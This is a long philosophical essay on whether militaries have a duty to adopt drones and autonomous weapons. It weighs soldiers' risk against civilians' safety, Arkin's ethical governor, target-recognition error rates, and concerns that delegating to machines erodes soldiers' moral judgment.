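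Drones can remove the conflict between soldiers' safety and civilians' safety. With nobody on board, a drone can fly low and slowly, and its crew can look for longer. Drone pilots accept almost none of the risks that Walzer asks soldiers to take. Olsthoorn points out that rejecting drones for this reason might put both the aircrew and the local people in more danger, just to prove the crew's valour. Risk to soldiers has no value in itself. The Japanese navy's manned torpedoes of the Second World War left their pilots no chance of survival, for a very small gain in accuracy.

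Drones can transfer risk in other ways, though. They make it possible to strike where nobody would have sent a crewed plane, so the right comparison for those strikes may be no attack at all. The Brooklyn Rail asks whether American targeted killings have moved risk from US citizens onto people who live near the strikes. Some of the risk could also return to the United States. The 2024 review of Strawser's paper observes that a drone pilot is a legitimate target and may be working at a base outside Las Vegas.

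### Kasher and Yadlin against Margalit and Walzer

In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argue that a state fighting terrorists should put its soldiers' safety ahead of that of some civilians. They put the state's own civilians first, then other civilians in territory it effectively controls, then its soldiers, then civilians in territory it doesn't control.

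Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that a state needs a compelling reason to endanger any of its citizens. In their view, a state is not responsible for terrorists operating among civilians in territory it doesn't control. Soldiers should still try to spare those civilians, they say, but don't have to put themselves in more danger to do so.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer reject this in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009), an essay in the New York Review of Books. They imagine that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has captured a kibbutz in northern Israel and is mixing with the civilians there. In one version the civilians are Israelis. In the others they are foreign volunteers who support Israel, foreign protesters who oppose it, or villagers brought from southern Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer hold that the Israeli army should take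 the same care in every version, because all these people are equally non-combatants. They also hold that soldiers must accept some risk to protect them.

Kasher and Yadlin are right that states have special duties to their own citizens. Such duties normally justify giving citizens more help, but they don't justify killing others to keep citizens safe. A father may rescue his daughter from a river before he rescues a stranger's child, but he may not swerve into a stranger's child to save his daughter from a crash. The point about control has a similar weakness, because a state is responsible for where its bombs land even if it isn't responsible for who lives next door to a terrorist.

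Neither side specifies how much danger to soldiers would justify how much harm to civilians. Margalit and Walzer don't say how much risk soldiers must accept. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, read strictly, would let a slight danger to one soldier outweigh the lives of many foreign civilians, and only the rule of proportionality would prevent this.

### Whether killing without risk is wrong in itself

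Some people object to killing an enemy who can't hit back, even when no civilian is near, partly because it feels unfair. In the First World War, Robert Graves decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. The political scientist Yvonne Chiu, whom Olsthoorn discusses, thinks such scruples are a category mistake, because war doesn't have to give both sides an equal chance. Strawser similarly holds that soldiers with a just cause have no duty to "fight fair" against soldiers without one.

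An essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA) puts the objection more carefully. Its author would gladly wear body armour, but sees a moral difference between protecting oneself from an enemy who can shoot and killing an enemy who cannot strike back. But armies have long used artillery and submarines to attack from beyond the enemy's reach. The Second Lateran Council condemned archers and crossbowmen in 1139, and few people now think that a crossbow is unfair. The enemy can also reach some drone pilots. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, point out that Ukrainian pilots near the front are in almost constant danger.

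*The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), by the legal scholar Paul Kahn, raises a deeper objection. On one common view, soldiers may kill each other in self-defence because each side endangers the other. A side that is in no danger can't appeal to self-defence. The paradox is that every army tries to make itself safe, but would lose its right to fight if it fully succeeded. Kahn concludes that war must then become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the use of force. This would be a large change, since police have to try to make an arrest and may not knowingly kill bystanders.

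The usual reply is that a threat to someone else is enough to justify killing. A drone pilot defending Poland in 1939 would have been protecting the people of Warsaw from danger, even though he was safe himself. Many philosophers also base the right to kill in war on something other than mutual risk, such as the enemy having made himself liable to be killed by taking part in an unjust attack. Kahn's view also seems to imply that a bomber pilot could regain the right to kill by flying low enough to be shot at, which is hard to believe.

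Kahn's conclusion is more persuasive when the target, like the men in Riesen's house, is not about to threaten anyone. The Brooklyn Rail describes leaked American procedures from 2011 and 2012 that gave forces sixty days to kill an approved target in Yemen or Somalia. It is hard to call a threat imminent if forces can wait two months to attack it. Rules closer to those of policing seem right in such cases because the threat is not imminent, whether or not the pilot is in danger.

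van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, also finds most arguments against risk-free killing inadequate. His main objection is to the surveillance. A crew that has watched a man for days knows him as a person rather than as a threat, and van der Linden thinks this makes it wrong to kill him. This would cause trouble for any duty to use drones, because long watching is also how crews avoid killing the wrong person.

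### Which duty should yield

Suppose a pilot in a just war can bomb an artillery position from high up, in complete safety, and expects to kill three civilians, which would be proportionate. From lower down, the pilot would expect to kill one civilian but would have a 1 in 200 chance of dying. Over 200 such strikes, flying low would, on average, save 400 civilians and lead to one pilot's death.

Margalit and Walzer would have the pilot fly low. Kasher and Yadlin would too if the civilians were the state's own or lived in territory it controlled; otherwise, they would let the pilot stay high. Strawser's principle does not override the requirements of justice, so if justice requires flying low, the risk to the pilot is no longer unnecessary. Riesen's extended principle adds a reason to fly low, since a pilot who wrongly kills three people is responsible for a greater wrong than one who wrongly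 kills one. Kahn might forbid the high attack, because a pilot in no danger would be bound by something like police rules.

Margalit and Walzer have the stronger argument in this case. The pilot would be killing those people, not merely failing to save them, and 400 lives clearly outweigh one. Soldiers' safety should give way here, but the case for protecting soldiers is stronger when the numbers of lives at stake on each side are closer.

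If the army also has a drone that can fly low, it should use the drone, as long as the crew can see as well as the pilot could. The army would then have less excuse for killing civilians. Rebera and Wood argue that it is reasonable to hold soldiers who are out of danger to a higher standard, because they have more time to think and can't claim they acted to survive. If a drone crew could wait an hour for the street to empty, it would have to, unless the guns were about to fire on someone else.

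## The case that autonomous weapons could be the more discriminating choice

A robot has no life to protect, so it can use force with even more restraint than a soldier who is out of danger. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, bases much of his case for autonomous weapons on this point. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls it by far the most compelling argument for moral gains from such weapons.

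### The soldier as the standard

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better in battle than human soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. A soldier who sees a figure in a dark doorway may feel he has to shoot first. A commander can instead send in a robot for a closer look, because no soldier dies if it is destroyed. Robots also needn't feel fear, or anger at the death of a friend. Arkin expects them to have better sensors than people, including radar that can see through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster.

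He also hopes that machines can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore or distort information that doesn't fit their existing beliefs. This may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin suggests that if robots obeyed the law of war better than soldiers, there might be a moral requirement to use them. Human Rights Watch has described a similar requirement to use precision-guided munitions in cities. But Arkin says robots will reach this level "not soon and not easily". He expects them to do so first in wars between states, in narrow situations where they assist soldiers, and he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. For now, his argument supports research more than it supports buying the weapons.

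The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, disputes that autonomous weapons need only do better than human soldiers. A soldier who deliberately or carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse it by saying that others kill three. Sparrow thinks the right standard may therefore be perfection, and that Arkin's argument works only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

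Sparrow is right about the soldier, who could have held his fire. His objection is less convincing for a commander choosing between two methods of attack that will both sometimes kill civilians by mistake. If a method must never make such mistakes, the commander has to call off nearly every attack near civilians. Otherwise, the people near the target have a claim to the less dangerous method, just as they have a claim to the less dangerous of two bombs. One doesn't need to be a consequentialist to accept that. The objection is much stronger if the commander knows that the machine can barely tell civilians from soldiers, because sending it would then be careless.

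Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, and replies that choosing between two threats isn't real consent. An attacker can't treat such a preference as permission, but it is still some evidence of which method the people at risk have more reason to fear.

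### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Much of Arkin's evidence about human soldiers comes from a US Army survey in Iraq between August and October 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups. It asked about ethics for the first time because commanders wanted to improve training. About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily.

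Arkin also quotes the finding that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and that 17 per cent thought they should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

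Published figures from the survey don't quite match. Arkin's figures imply that 55 per cent of soldiers would report such a killing, but *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44 per cent. It also reports that 13 per cent of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of about 10 per cent.

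By any of these figures, many soldiers fell well short of what their army expected. But the questions about the troops' own conduct covered insults, broken property and blows, not killings. The answers depended on what troops were willing to admit and what each considered "necessary". Soldiers who said they wouldn't report a friend may never have seen anything to report. The survey covered one country's troops at one point in one war, and it can't show how a robot would have behaved in their place.

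Human conduct can also improve. After the survey, a US division in Iraq gave its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own leaders used clips from war films to start discussions. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 afterwards. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who said they would report the killing of an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and some soldiers may simply have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Still, a robot should have to do better than soldiers who have had such training, because the training costs much less than a robot.

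Warner and colleagues also found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. This supports Arkin's case, because an army could send robots into the worst of the fighting. But his points about emotion favour robots in the places where they are worst at recognising targets. Soldiers mistreat civilians mostly at close quarters, for example while searching houses, and that is where a machine would be least able to tell civilians from combatants. At sea, where machines can recognise targets most easily, angry sailors rarely come near civilians.

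### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a system to stop a robot from firing unlawfully, which it called an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It works as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes to fire at something.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
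3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and apply to every mission, while others come from the orders for a particular mission. If any prohibition applies, the robot doesn't fire.
4. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an instruction to destroy enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds its fire even though nothing forbids the shot.
5. It estimates the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release points, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and finds the one that would do the least damage. It then checks whether the importance of the target justifies that much damage. Importance runs from 1, which justifies no collateral damage, to 5, which can justify a lot.
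6. If the harm is acceptable, the robot fires. If not, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.

The laboratory tested this only in simulation, and Arkin calls the work "baby-steps". In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

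The taxi example shows a flaw in the governor's design. The published procedure stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so the governor never compared the bomb with the four Hellfire missiles the drone also carried. In the simulation, each missile had a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb, but the missiles endangered bystanders within only 20 feet, and the bomb within 2,000. If the missiles' chances are independent, all four together would have had a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, and might well have spared the taxi. The procedure satisfies proportionality, but a commander taking proper precautions would at least have considered the missiles. Programmers could easily fix the procedure.

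Other problems are harder to fix. The governor relies on the robot having already identified the target correctly, and Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". People also have to decide how important a target is and how much harm it justifies. Sparrow points out that this depends on things like whether there will be another chance to strike and how the enemy will respond, so a score set before take-off may be wrong an hour later.

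Arkin also suggests that a human could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Others propose that the robot ask for help when it is unsure, but Sparrow replies that a machine with poor ethical judgement can't be trusted to detect when its judgement is poor. This objection seems right for hard questions of proportionality but is less persuasive for identification, because a program doesn't need to understand ethics to measure how often it is right about blurred images.

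Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get little or no feedback, so he couldn't say whether the Pentagon meant to use the design.

### Software that can only block a strike

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, propose a much more limited system called minimally just AI. Their software would recognise people and objects that attackers must normally spare, such as a surrendering soldier or a hospital with a red cross on its roof, and stop the weapon from striking them. If a missile's camera picked up an emblem on an ambulance that the attacking crew had missed, for instance, the missile might turn away. The software wouldn't assess whether an attack is required or proportionate.

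The duty is probably easiest to defend for software that can only prevent strikes. If it fails to recognize an ambulance, the people inside are no worse off than they would have been without the software. Such software also avoids most objections to autonomous weapons, since a person can still choose every target.

Software that blocks strikes on marked hospitals could still lead to deaths by blocking legitimate strikes. Suppose one strike in 100 is heading for a marked hospital by mistake and would kill 20 people. If the software stops half of these strikes, it saves an average of 10 lives per 100 strikes. Suppose it also wrongly blocks two strikes in every 100. If the crew can try again an hour later, the delay hardly matters, and the army should install the software. But if each wrongly blocked strike would have stopped a rocket launcher from killing ten people, 20 people die as a result.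 Letting crews override the software would help with urgent targets, but a crew that mistakes the hospital for a barracks may override it too.

Crews might also check targets less carefully if they expect the missile to catch their mistakes, and an enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. The benefit is limited in any case, because most civilians don't wear an emblem. These are reasons to test the software and keep expectations low, but they are weak reasons to leave it out if it is cheap and works.

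However, a duty to install this software wouldn't be a duty to adopt autonomous weapons, because an army could put the same software in a missile that a pilot aims.

### Tanks, uniforms and a cleaner with a mop

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends autonomous weapons against critics who say they break the rule of distinction because they can't reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. He replies that the rule governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb can't tell a soldier from a child either, so the duty to distinguish falls on whoever drops it. For each autonomous weapon, a commander has to ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and who will be near it.

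In a war between regular armies, distinction often means recognising objects. Military aircraft fly much faster than airliners, warships look different from civilian vessels, and an incoming missile can only be hostile. If the targets are people, Wood thinks a machine needs to recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier in the same position could. A machine that does this badly may still be lawful to use where no civilians are expected.

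Wood then argues that using an autonomous weapon can be obligatory. In Wood's example, an enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb that would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous drone with a gun that recognises uniforms very well but weapons only fairly well. The drone would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal.

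It is disturbing that the drone would pick out a cleaner and shoot her, whereas the bomb would kill her as a side effect. Wood answers that in both cases the attacker is aiming at the command centre and expects some civilians to die. The cleaner also has good reason to prefer the drone, because she has nearly an even chance of surviving it and no chance of surviving the bomb. At the midpoints of Wood's ranges, the drone kills about four of the seven or eight civilians.

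The example works because Wood allows only two options. If the drone has a working video link, a person could check each target before the drone fires, and would probably notice the mop. The attacker might also wait until fewer civilians are in the building. Wood's argument shows that the drone is better than the bomb, but a commander would have to rule out these options before being obliged to let the drone choose its own targets.

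### Surrender, wounds and disguise

Critics say machines can't recognise surrender because they can't read intentions. Wood replies that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, for example by dropping their weapons and raising their hands. Machines can recognise such gestures, and he says some existing systems already do.

Wounds are harder to recognise. The law protects people whom an attacker should recognise as incapacitated, given the information reasonably available. A soldier clearing a trench can see who is unconscious, but a jet pilot firing on the same trench can't, and the law doesn't require the pilot to. Wood would apply the same standard to machines, so the care required would depend on how close they are to the target and what their sensors can detect.

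This makes his own example harder to defend. A drone that flies into an office is in much the same position as the soldier in the trench. If it shoots everyone in uniform, it will shoot officers with their hands up, even though it is close enough to see them. The bomb would kill them too, but by Wood's reasoning the drone's user has a duty of care that the bomber doesn't. An army also shouldn't be able to reduce its obligations by buying worse cameras, so it must have some duty to fit decent ones.

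Wood recommends holding fire on fighters without uniforms until they take part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a weapon at someone. A cautious program would treat lookouts and people who phone in mortar positions as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence against them. This caution suits Arkin's robots, which can let the enemy shoot first, but it is riskier when soldiers are standing next to the robot, because the enemy may shoot at them.

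Sparrow gives examples that no simple rule about weapons or uniforms would cover. In some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and old tanks end up in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier lying alone may look just like one waiting in ambush, and a warship that is barely afloat may look the same on radar as one that can fight. Writing in 2016, Sparrow doubted that computers could handle such cases without human-level general intelligence. AI systems have since become far better at interpreting images in context, so it would be rash to assume that they can't handle these cases. But the most capable systems run in data centres, and a weapon operating without a radio link can use only its onboard computer.

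Enemies will also try to deceive these weapons. Fighters can hide their rifles until a drone has passed, or pretend to surrender. These tricks fool people too, but soldiers differ from one another and become suspicious. A trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy until someone updates it.

### How accurate recognition would have to be

Wood's public evidence on recognition is thin. For his claim that machines can already identify uniforms, he cites a think-tank report from 2016 and a law journal article from 2020. Recent trials in realistic conditions would be much better evidence, particularly if they reported how often the machine mistook civilians for fighters, though a single accuracy figure could still mislead.

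Suppose a weapon correctly identifies 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of civilians as fighters. In a district with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it would pick out 19 fighters and about 10 civilians, so roughly a third of the people it attacked would be civilians. Along a trench with 100 soldiers and two civilians, it would pick out 95 soldiers and, on average, 0.02 civilians. The weapon would be discriminating in the trench but not in the district, even though its error rates are the same, because the district has far more civilians for each fighter.

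A good result on a test range with clear views and few civilians would show very little about how an autonomous weapon would perform in a city. Without realistic error rates for the places where an army intends to fight, nobody can know whether the weapon would be the more discriminating choice there.

### Whether such machines should kill at all

Wood argued in an earlier paper that a robot's having no life to lose may also be a reason not to give it lethal weapons. A soldier in a doorway may have to kill an enemy because using less force could get him killed. If a robot could disable the same enemy without killing him, and nobody else was in danger, killing him would be unnecessary. Erich Riesen uses a similar idea in the longer paper that his Blog of the APA post summarises. He argues for developing autonomous weapons because they could make non-lethal warfare possible and spare both enemy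 soldiers and civilians.

If this argument is right, lethal autonomous weapons aimed at people would be unnecessary. It is attractive partly because mistakes made with non-lethal weapons are less serious. A drone that stunned everyone in Wood's command centre would give the cleaner a bad headache, whereas a lethal attack could kill the cleaner.

Practical obstacles limit the argument that robots could stun soldiers instead of killing them. A stunned soldier recovers, so someone has to take him prisoner, which could put the captors at risk. Other soldiers may also be in danger while the robot tries the gentler method. Treaties ban some obvious methods, including tear gas as a means of warfare and lasers designed to blind. The argument is strongest when robots are clearing a building with captors close behind, and much weaker in an open battle. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles,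 since they have no one aboard.

### A human working with a machine

Arkin compares a robot acting alone with a soldier acting alone. Sparrow objects that the right comparison is with a human working with a machine, which could have many of the same advantages. A remotely controlled robot can carry the better sensors and go in for a closer look while its operator stays safe. The operator may still get angry, but doesn't have to shoot first to survive. Even the *Vincennes* is doubtful evidence for taking people out of the decision. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing while some of the crew reported that it was descending, so a better display might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

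In the district with 980 civilians, the weapon wrongly identified about ten of them as targets. If a person reviewed each target and caught eight mistakes in ten, the weapon would attack about two civilians instead of ten. The reviewer would need time and a clear picture to do this. Without these, the army would have the drawbacks of an autonomous weapon without its speed.

Autonomy matters most when a person can't control the weapon. Sparrow notes that an enemy may jam radio links or destroy satellites, that submarines have to stay out of contact in combat, and that air combat may become too fast for human reactions. In some of these settings, machines can also recognise targets fairly easily. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might prove more reliable than people against ships, aircraft and tanks in a limited area. He still favours a ban because he thinks sending robots to kill people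 disrespects those people. A duty to use autonomous weapons, if one exists, is most likely to apply in these settings, when the alternative is a less discriminating weapon and the attack can't wait.

A commander with a working link should normally have a person check each target in a town. If the enemy jams the link and the attack can't wait until it is restored, the commander faces something like Wood's choice between the bomb and the drone.

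## Soldiers' virtue as a limit on the duty

Choosing well between a bomb and a drone takes judgment, and some philosophers worry that armies will have less of it as they leave more to machines. On their view, a weapon that spares civilians may still deprive an army of soldiers of good character. How far this limits the duty to adopt such weapons depends on why character matters. Good soldiers may protect people whom the law doesn't, they may have skills that no army can safely lose, or their character may be worth having for its own sake.

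### What a virtue is

Most of these philosophers start from Aristotle, who held that a virtue is a lasting trait people acquire by practice. It leads them to notice what matters in a situation, feel appropriately about it and act well. Good intentions aren't enough to make someone virtuous. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) gives the example of honest people, who have learned whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it.

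Aristotle thought a virtuous person must reliably choose the right act for its own sake, so skill alone isn't enough for virtue. A sniper who can tell fighters from farmers, but spares the farmers only because a camera is running, is skilled but not virtuous.

Courage is the best known of the martial virtues. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019) describes a courageous soldier as one who knows when it is right to advance on the enemy and has the strength of character to do it. Moral courage is the willingness to risk disapproval or punishment to do what is right, such as refusing an unlawful order. Justice means giving people what they have a claim to. For a soldier, that includes attacking only legitimate targets and taking care not to harm anyone else.

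Mercy goes further than justice. Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, defines mercy as choosing, out of compassion, not to kill or cause suffering even when one could do so and would be justified. Practical wisdom is a soldier's ability to judge what the other virtues require in a particular case, such as whether an advance would be brave or reckless.

Armies want these traits partly because rules need interpreting and soldiers can't look them up in a firefight. Sparrow also allows for a more cynical explanation, that talk of warrior virtue helps persuade poor people to enlist. But he points out that this could only work if many soldiers believed it.

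### Restraint beyond the law

The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers who are asleep, eating or undressed, but it doesn't require them to. Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who chose not to shoot. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a man ran along the enemy trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Robert Graves didn't shoot an enemy soldier he saw bathing, but he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man.

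In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* (2025), the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky describe the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. Actual harm is usually lower because people decline to use force that the law permits, whether out of compassion, for political reasons, or for no clear reason. They argue that if an army programmed a weapon to attack every lawful target it found, the permission would become an instruction, and actual harm would rise to the ceiling.

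The stories are about sparing soldiers, but the argument also matters for civilians, since a lawful attack may kill some of them. Suppose soldiers come across 100 lawful targets and attack 70, killing an average of 0.5 civilians per attack, or 35 in total. A machine that kills an average of 0.4 per attack but strikes all 100 targets will kill 40, so more civilians die even though the machine is more discriminating in each attack. To kill fewer civilians in total than the soldiers, it would have to average fewer than 0.35 per attack.

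This is a strong reason to count attacks as well as deaths per attack, but a weaker reason to reject the machine, because the army could set it to attack less often. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon that sometimes held back would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that anyone plans to build one. But a commander could restrain a machine without making it imitate compassion. If it were limited to the 70 most important targets, it would kill 28 civilians, assuming the rate per attack stayed the same. The commander couldn't easily program in Orwell's reason for not shooting, because Orwell discovered it only when he saw the man's trousers.

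Soldiers who are free to show more restraint than the law requires also sometimes show less, as the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq suggests. Nobody counts the people whom soldiers decide not to shoot, so it is hard to know whether mercy saves more lives than anger takes. Shany and Shereshevsky don't claim that it does. They concede that autonomous weapons might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the loss of choice, and they don't call for an absolute ban. They also don't generally extend the argument to software that recommends targets, because the person receiving a recommendation can still decline it.

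Ray Ramos's account of the 2009 firefight is meant to support human judgment, but it describes a mistaken order to fire rather than an act of restraint. When he gave the order, his platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour fight. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. That was honest and took moral courage, but it did not undo the Rangers' injuries.

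A better example from Ramos is a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which by reading behaviour and context, whereas he thinks AI only computes probabilities. He may be right about how AI works, but the child would still be safer with the machine if it mistook fewer children for bombers. To the extent that soldiers' virtue matters because it protects people, militaries should prefer a weapon that protects people better, as long as the comparison includes the attacks that soldiers would have called off.

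### How delegation could erode judgment

Vallor is more worried about what happens to soldiers over time. Her argument has five steps:

1. Military virtue depends on moral skills, such as recognising when force is justified and how much is enough.
2. People acquire these skills by making such decisions repeatedly and having others who are already good at it correct them. Textbooks and legal briefings can't replace this.
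3. Autonomous weapons would take over many of the decisions.
4. Supervising the weapons would not provide the same practice. A supervisor might have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and might be watching dozens or hundreds of machines.
5. Soldiers would therefore lose the skills, or never acquire them, and would lose the virtues that depend on them.

The fourth step is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight to keep autonomous weapons safe. Vallor argues that people are fit to overrule a decision only if they have learned to make that kind of decision themselves. The first supervisors of autonomous weapons may have years of combat experience, but their successors may have only supervised. They would then have little basis for telling a good strike from a bad one.

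Vallor doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable. She calls deskilling an empirical question and notes that computers have often freed office workers from filing and copying to do harder work. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she says that technology can also improve people's moral skills, though market and cultural forces aren't currently pushing it that way. She also credits the philosopher Don Howard with pointing out that an army can deskill its officers without machines, by giving them templates and decision trees to follow.

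Gökhan Güneysu restates the argument with more alarm in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) and combines it with Herbert Kelman's explanation of how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman thought people stop making moral judgments when an authority approves the killing, when the work becomes routine, and when they no longer see the victims as individuals. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to create all three conditions. For example, after a run of successes, soldiers might treat a machine's suggestions like orders from a seasoned veteran.

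### The evidence for deskilling

Most of the evidence for deskilling comes from civilian work. Harry Braverman described in 1974 how automation devalued machinists' skills, and Ruth Rinard found in 1996 that new technology had broken up nurses' work and deskilled them. Güneysu thinks it natural to expect the same in armies. Güneysu also discusses three critics of Vallor's prediction. Guha and Galliott call it speculative, and Nigel Biggar says soldiers will instead be "differently skilled". Güneysu answers that different skills may simply be lesser ones. That is possible, but it doesn't show whether soldiers' skills will decline or only change.

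Güneysu also sees early signs of moral deskilling in Gaza. According to the journalist Yuval Abraham, Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target, just to check that the person was male. Güneysu adds reports of soldiers ridiculing the dead.

If these reports are accurate, they describe terrible conduct but are poor evidence of lost skill. The army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the reasons behind them. An officer who doesn't check because nobody requires it may still know how to. Güneysu mentions other likely causes, including harsh rules of engagement that predate the software, and says further research is needed to separate them. A better test would be to switch such a system off and see whether officers who had relied on it made worse decisions than they used to.

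The study of ethics training in Iraq casts doubt on Vallor's second step, because it found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. If practice in war made people better at using force, one might expect soldiers who had seen more combat to behave better. Vallor could reply that practice builds virtue only under good guidance and that bad practice builds bad habits, and Aristotle would agree. But then her case for leaving decisions with soldiers depends on their having good leaders with time to correct them.

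In *Tools of war and virtue*, Sigurd Hovd (2023) argues, against Vallor, that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good traits. If an army bought an autonomous weapon and then disbanded the office that investigated civilian deaths, every officer might be as conscientious as before, but the army would be worse at learning from its mistakes. If Hovd is right, a government could prevent much of the harm by keeping such offices open, which is easier than preserving the character of every soldier.

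### Keeping soldiers in practice

Deskilling would still matter to civilians if it happened, because soldiers would keep making some decisions themselves. Suppose an army carries out 150 strikes a year and hands 100 of them to an autonomous weapon, which cuts civilian deaths in those strikes from 60 to 40. Soldiers still decide the other 50 strikes, which used to kill an average of 0.5 civilians each. If lack of practice raises that average to 0.8, 15 more people die, and the weapon saves only five lives overall. If it rises above 0.9, more civilians die than before the army adopted the weapon.

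The army could keep its soldiers in practice by letting them decide ten of the 100 strikes. At the old rate, those ten would kill six people instead of four. It might be worth accepting two more deaths to prevent 15. Hospitals do something similar when they let trainee surgeons operate on patients, who benefit from living in a society that trains surgeons. But the people near a target may gain nothing, and unlike patients, they can't refuse.

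A less troubling method would be for soldiers to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. The army could then compare the two answers and let the soldier's "no" stop the strike when there is time. This resembles Vallor's suggestion that AI could give soldiers feedback on their decisions and point out morally important features of the battlefield. She doubts that simulators can teach virtue, because nothing in them has the gravity of a real decision, but a soldier whose "no" might save someone would be making a real decision.

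An army that can protect civilians equally well by training its crews may choose to do that instead of adopting a new weapon. In this respect soldiers' virtue limits the duty, at least for armies whose soldiers have much room for improvement. Usually, though, an army can do both, and a well-trained crew will kill fewer people with an accurate bomb than with an inaccurate one.

### Deciding when to delegate

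A commander also needs good judgment to decide whether to use an autonomous weapon at all. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) discuss systems so complex that neither users nor developers can see how they turn inputs into outputs. Wood and Rebera think commanders can sometimes use such systems responsibly anyway, much as a skilled handler can work with a dog by learning to read its behaviour. Commanders need honesty to admit what they don't understand, and courage to act on that admission.

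Their most original idea is that judgment is a finite resource, which people use up by making decisions and replenish by resting. In their example, a commander watching an enemy mobilise aircraft and ground vehicles can cope for now, but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might then let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles, so that she has enough judgment left for decisions about people.

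Wood and Rebera's answer to deskilling is that commanders should by default make decisions themselves, and delegate only when they would otherwise run out of judgment. They imagine a commander's remaining judgment as a meter that runs from 100 to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, because otherwise some of the delegation was unnecessary. They admit that this may not protect a narrow skill that commanders always delegate first, and that they know of no sure way to prevent its loss. Losing the skill of shooting down missiles may not matter much, since people are often too slow at it anyway, but losing the ability to recognise surrender would matter far more.

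The meter is an imperfect guide. A commander who plans to finish the day near 0 on it will have nothing left for a surprise attack at dusk. Tired people are also bad at judging how tired they are. Ramos's platoon had been fighting for twenty hours when he gave his order, and by his account he trusted what he was hearing. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by arguing that a superior should take decisions away from someone who isn't fit to make them.

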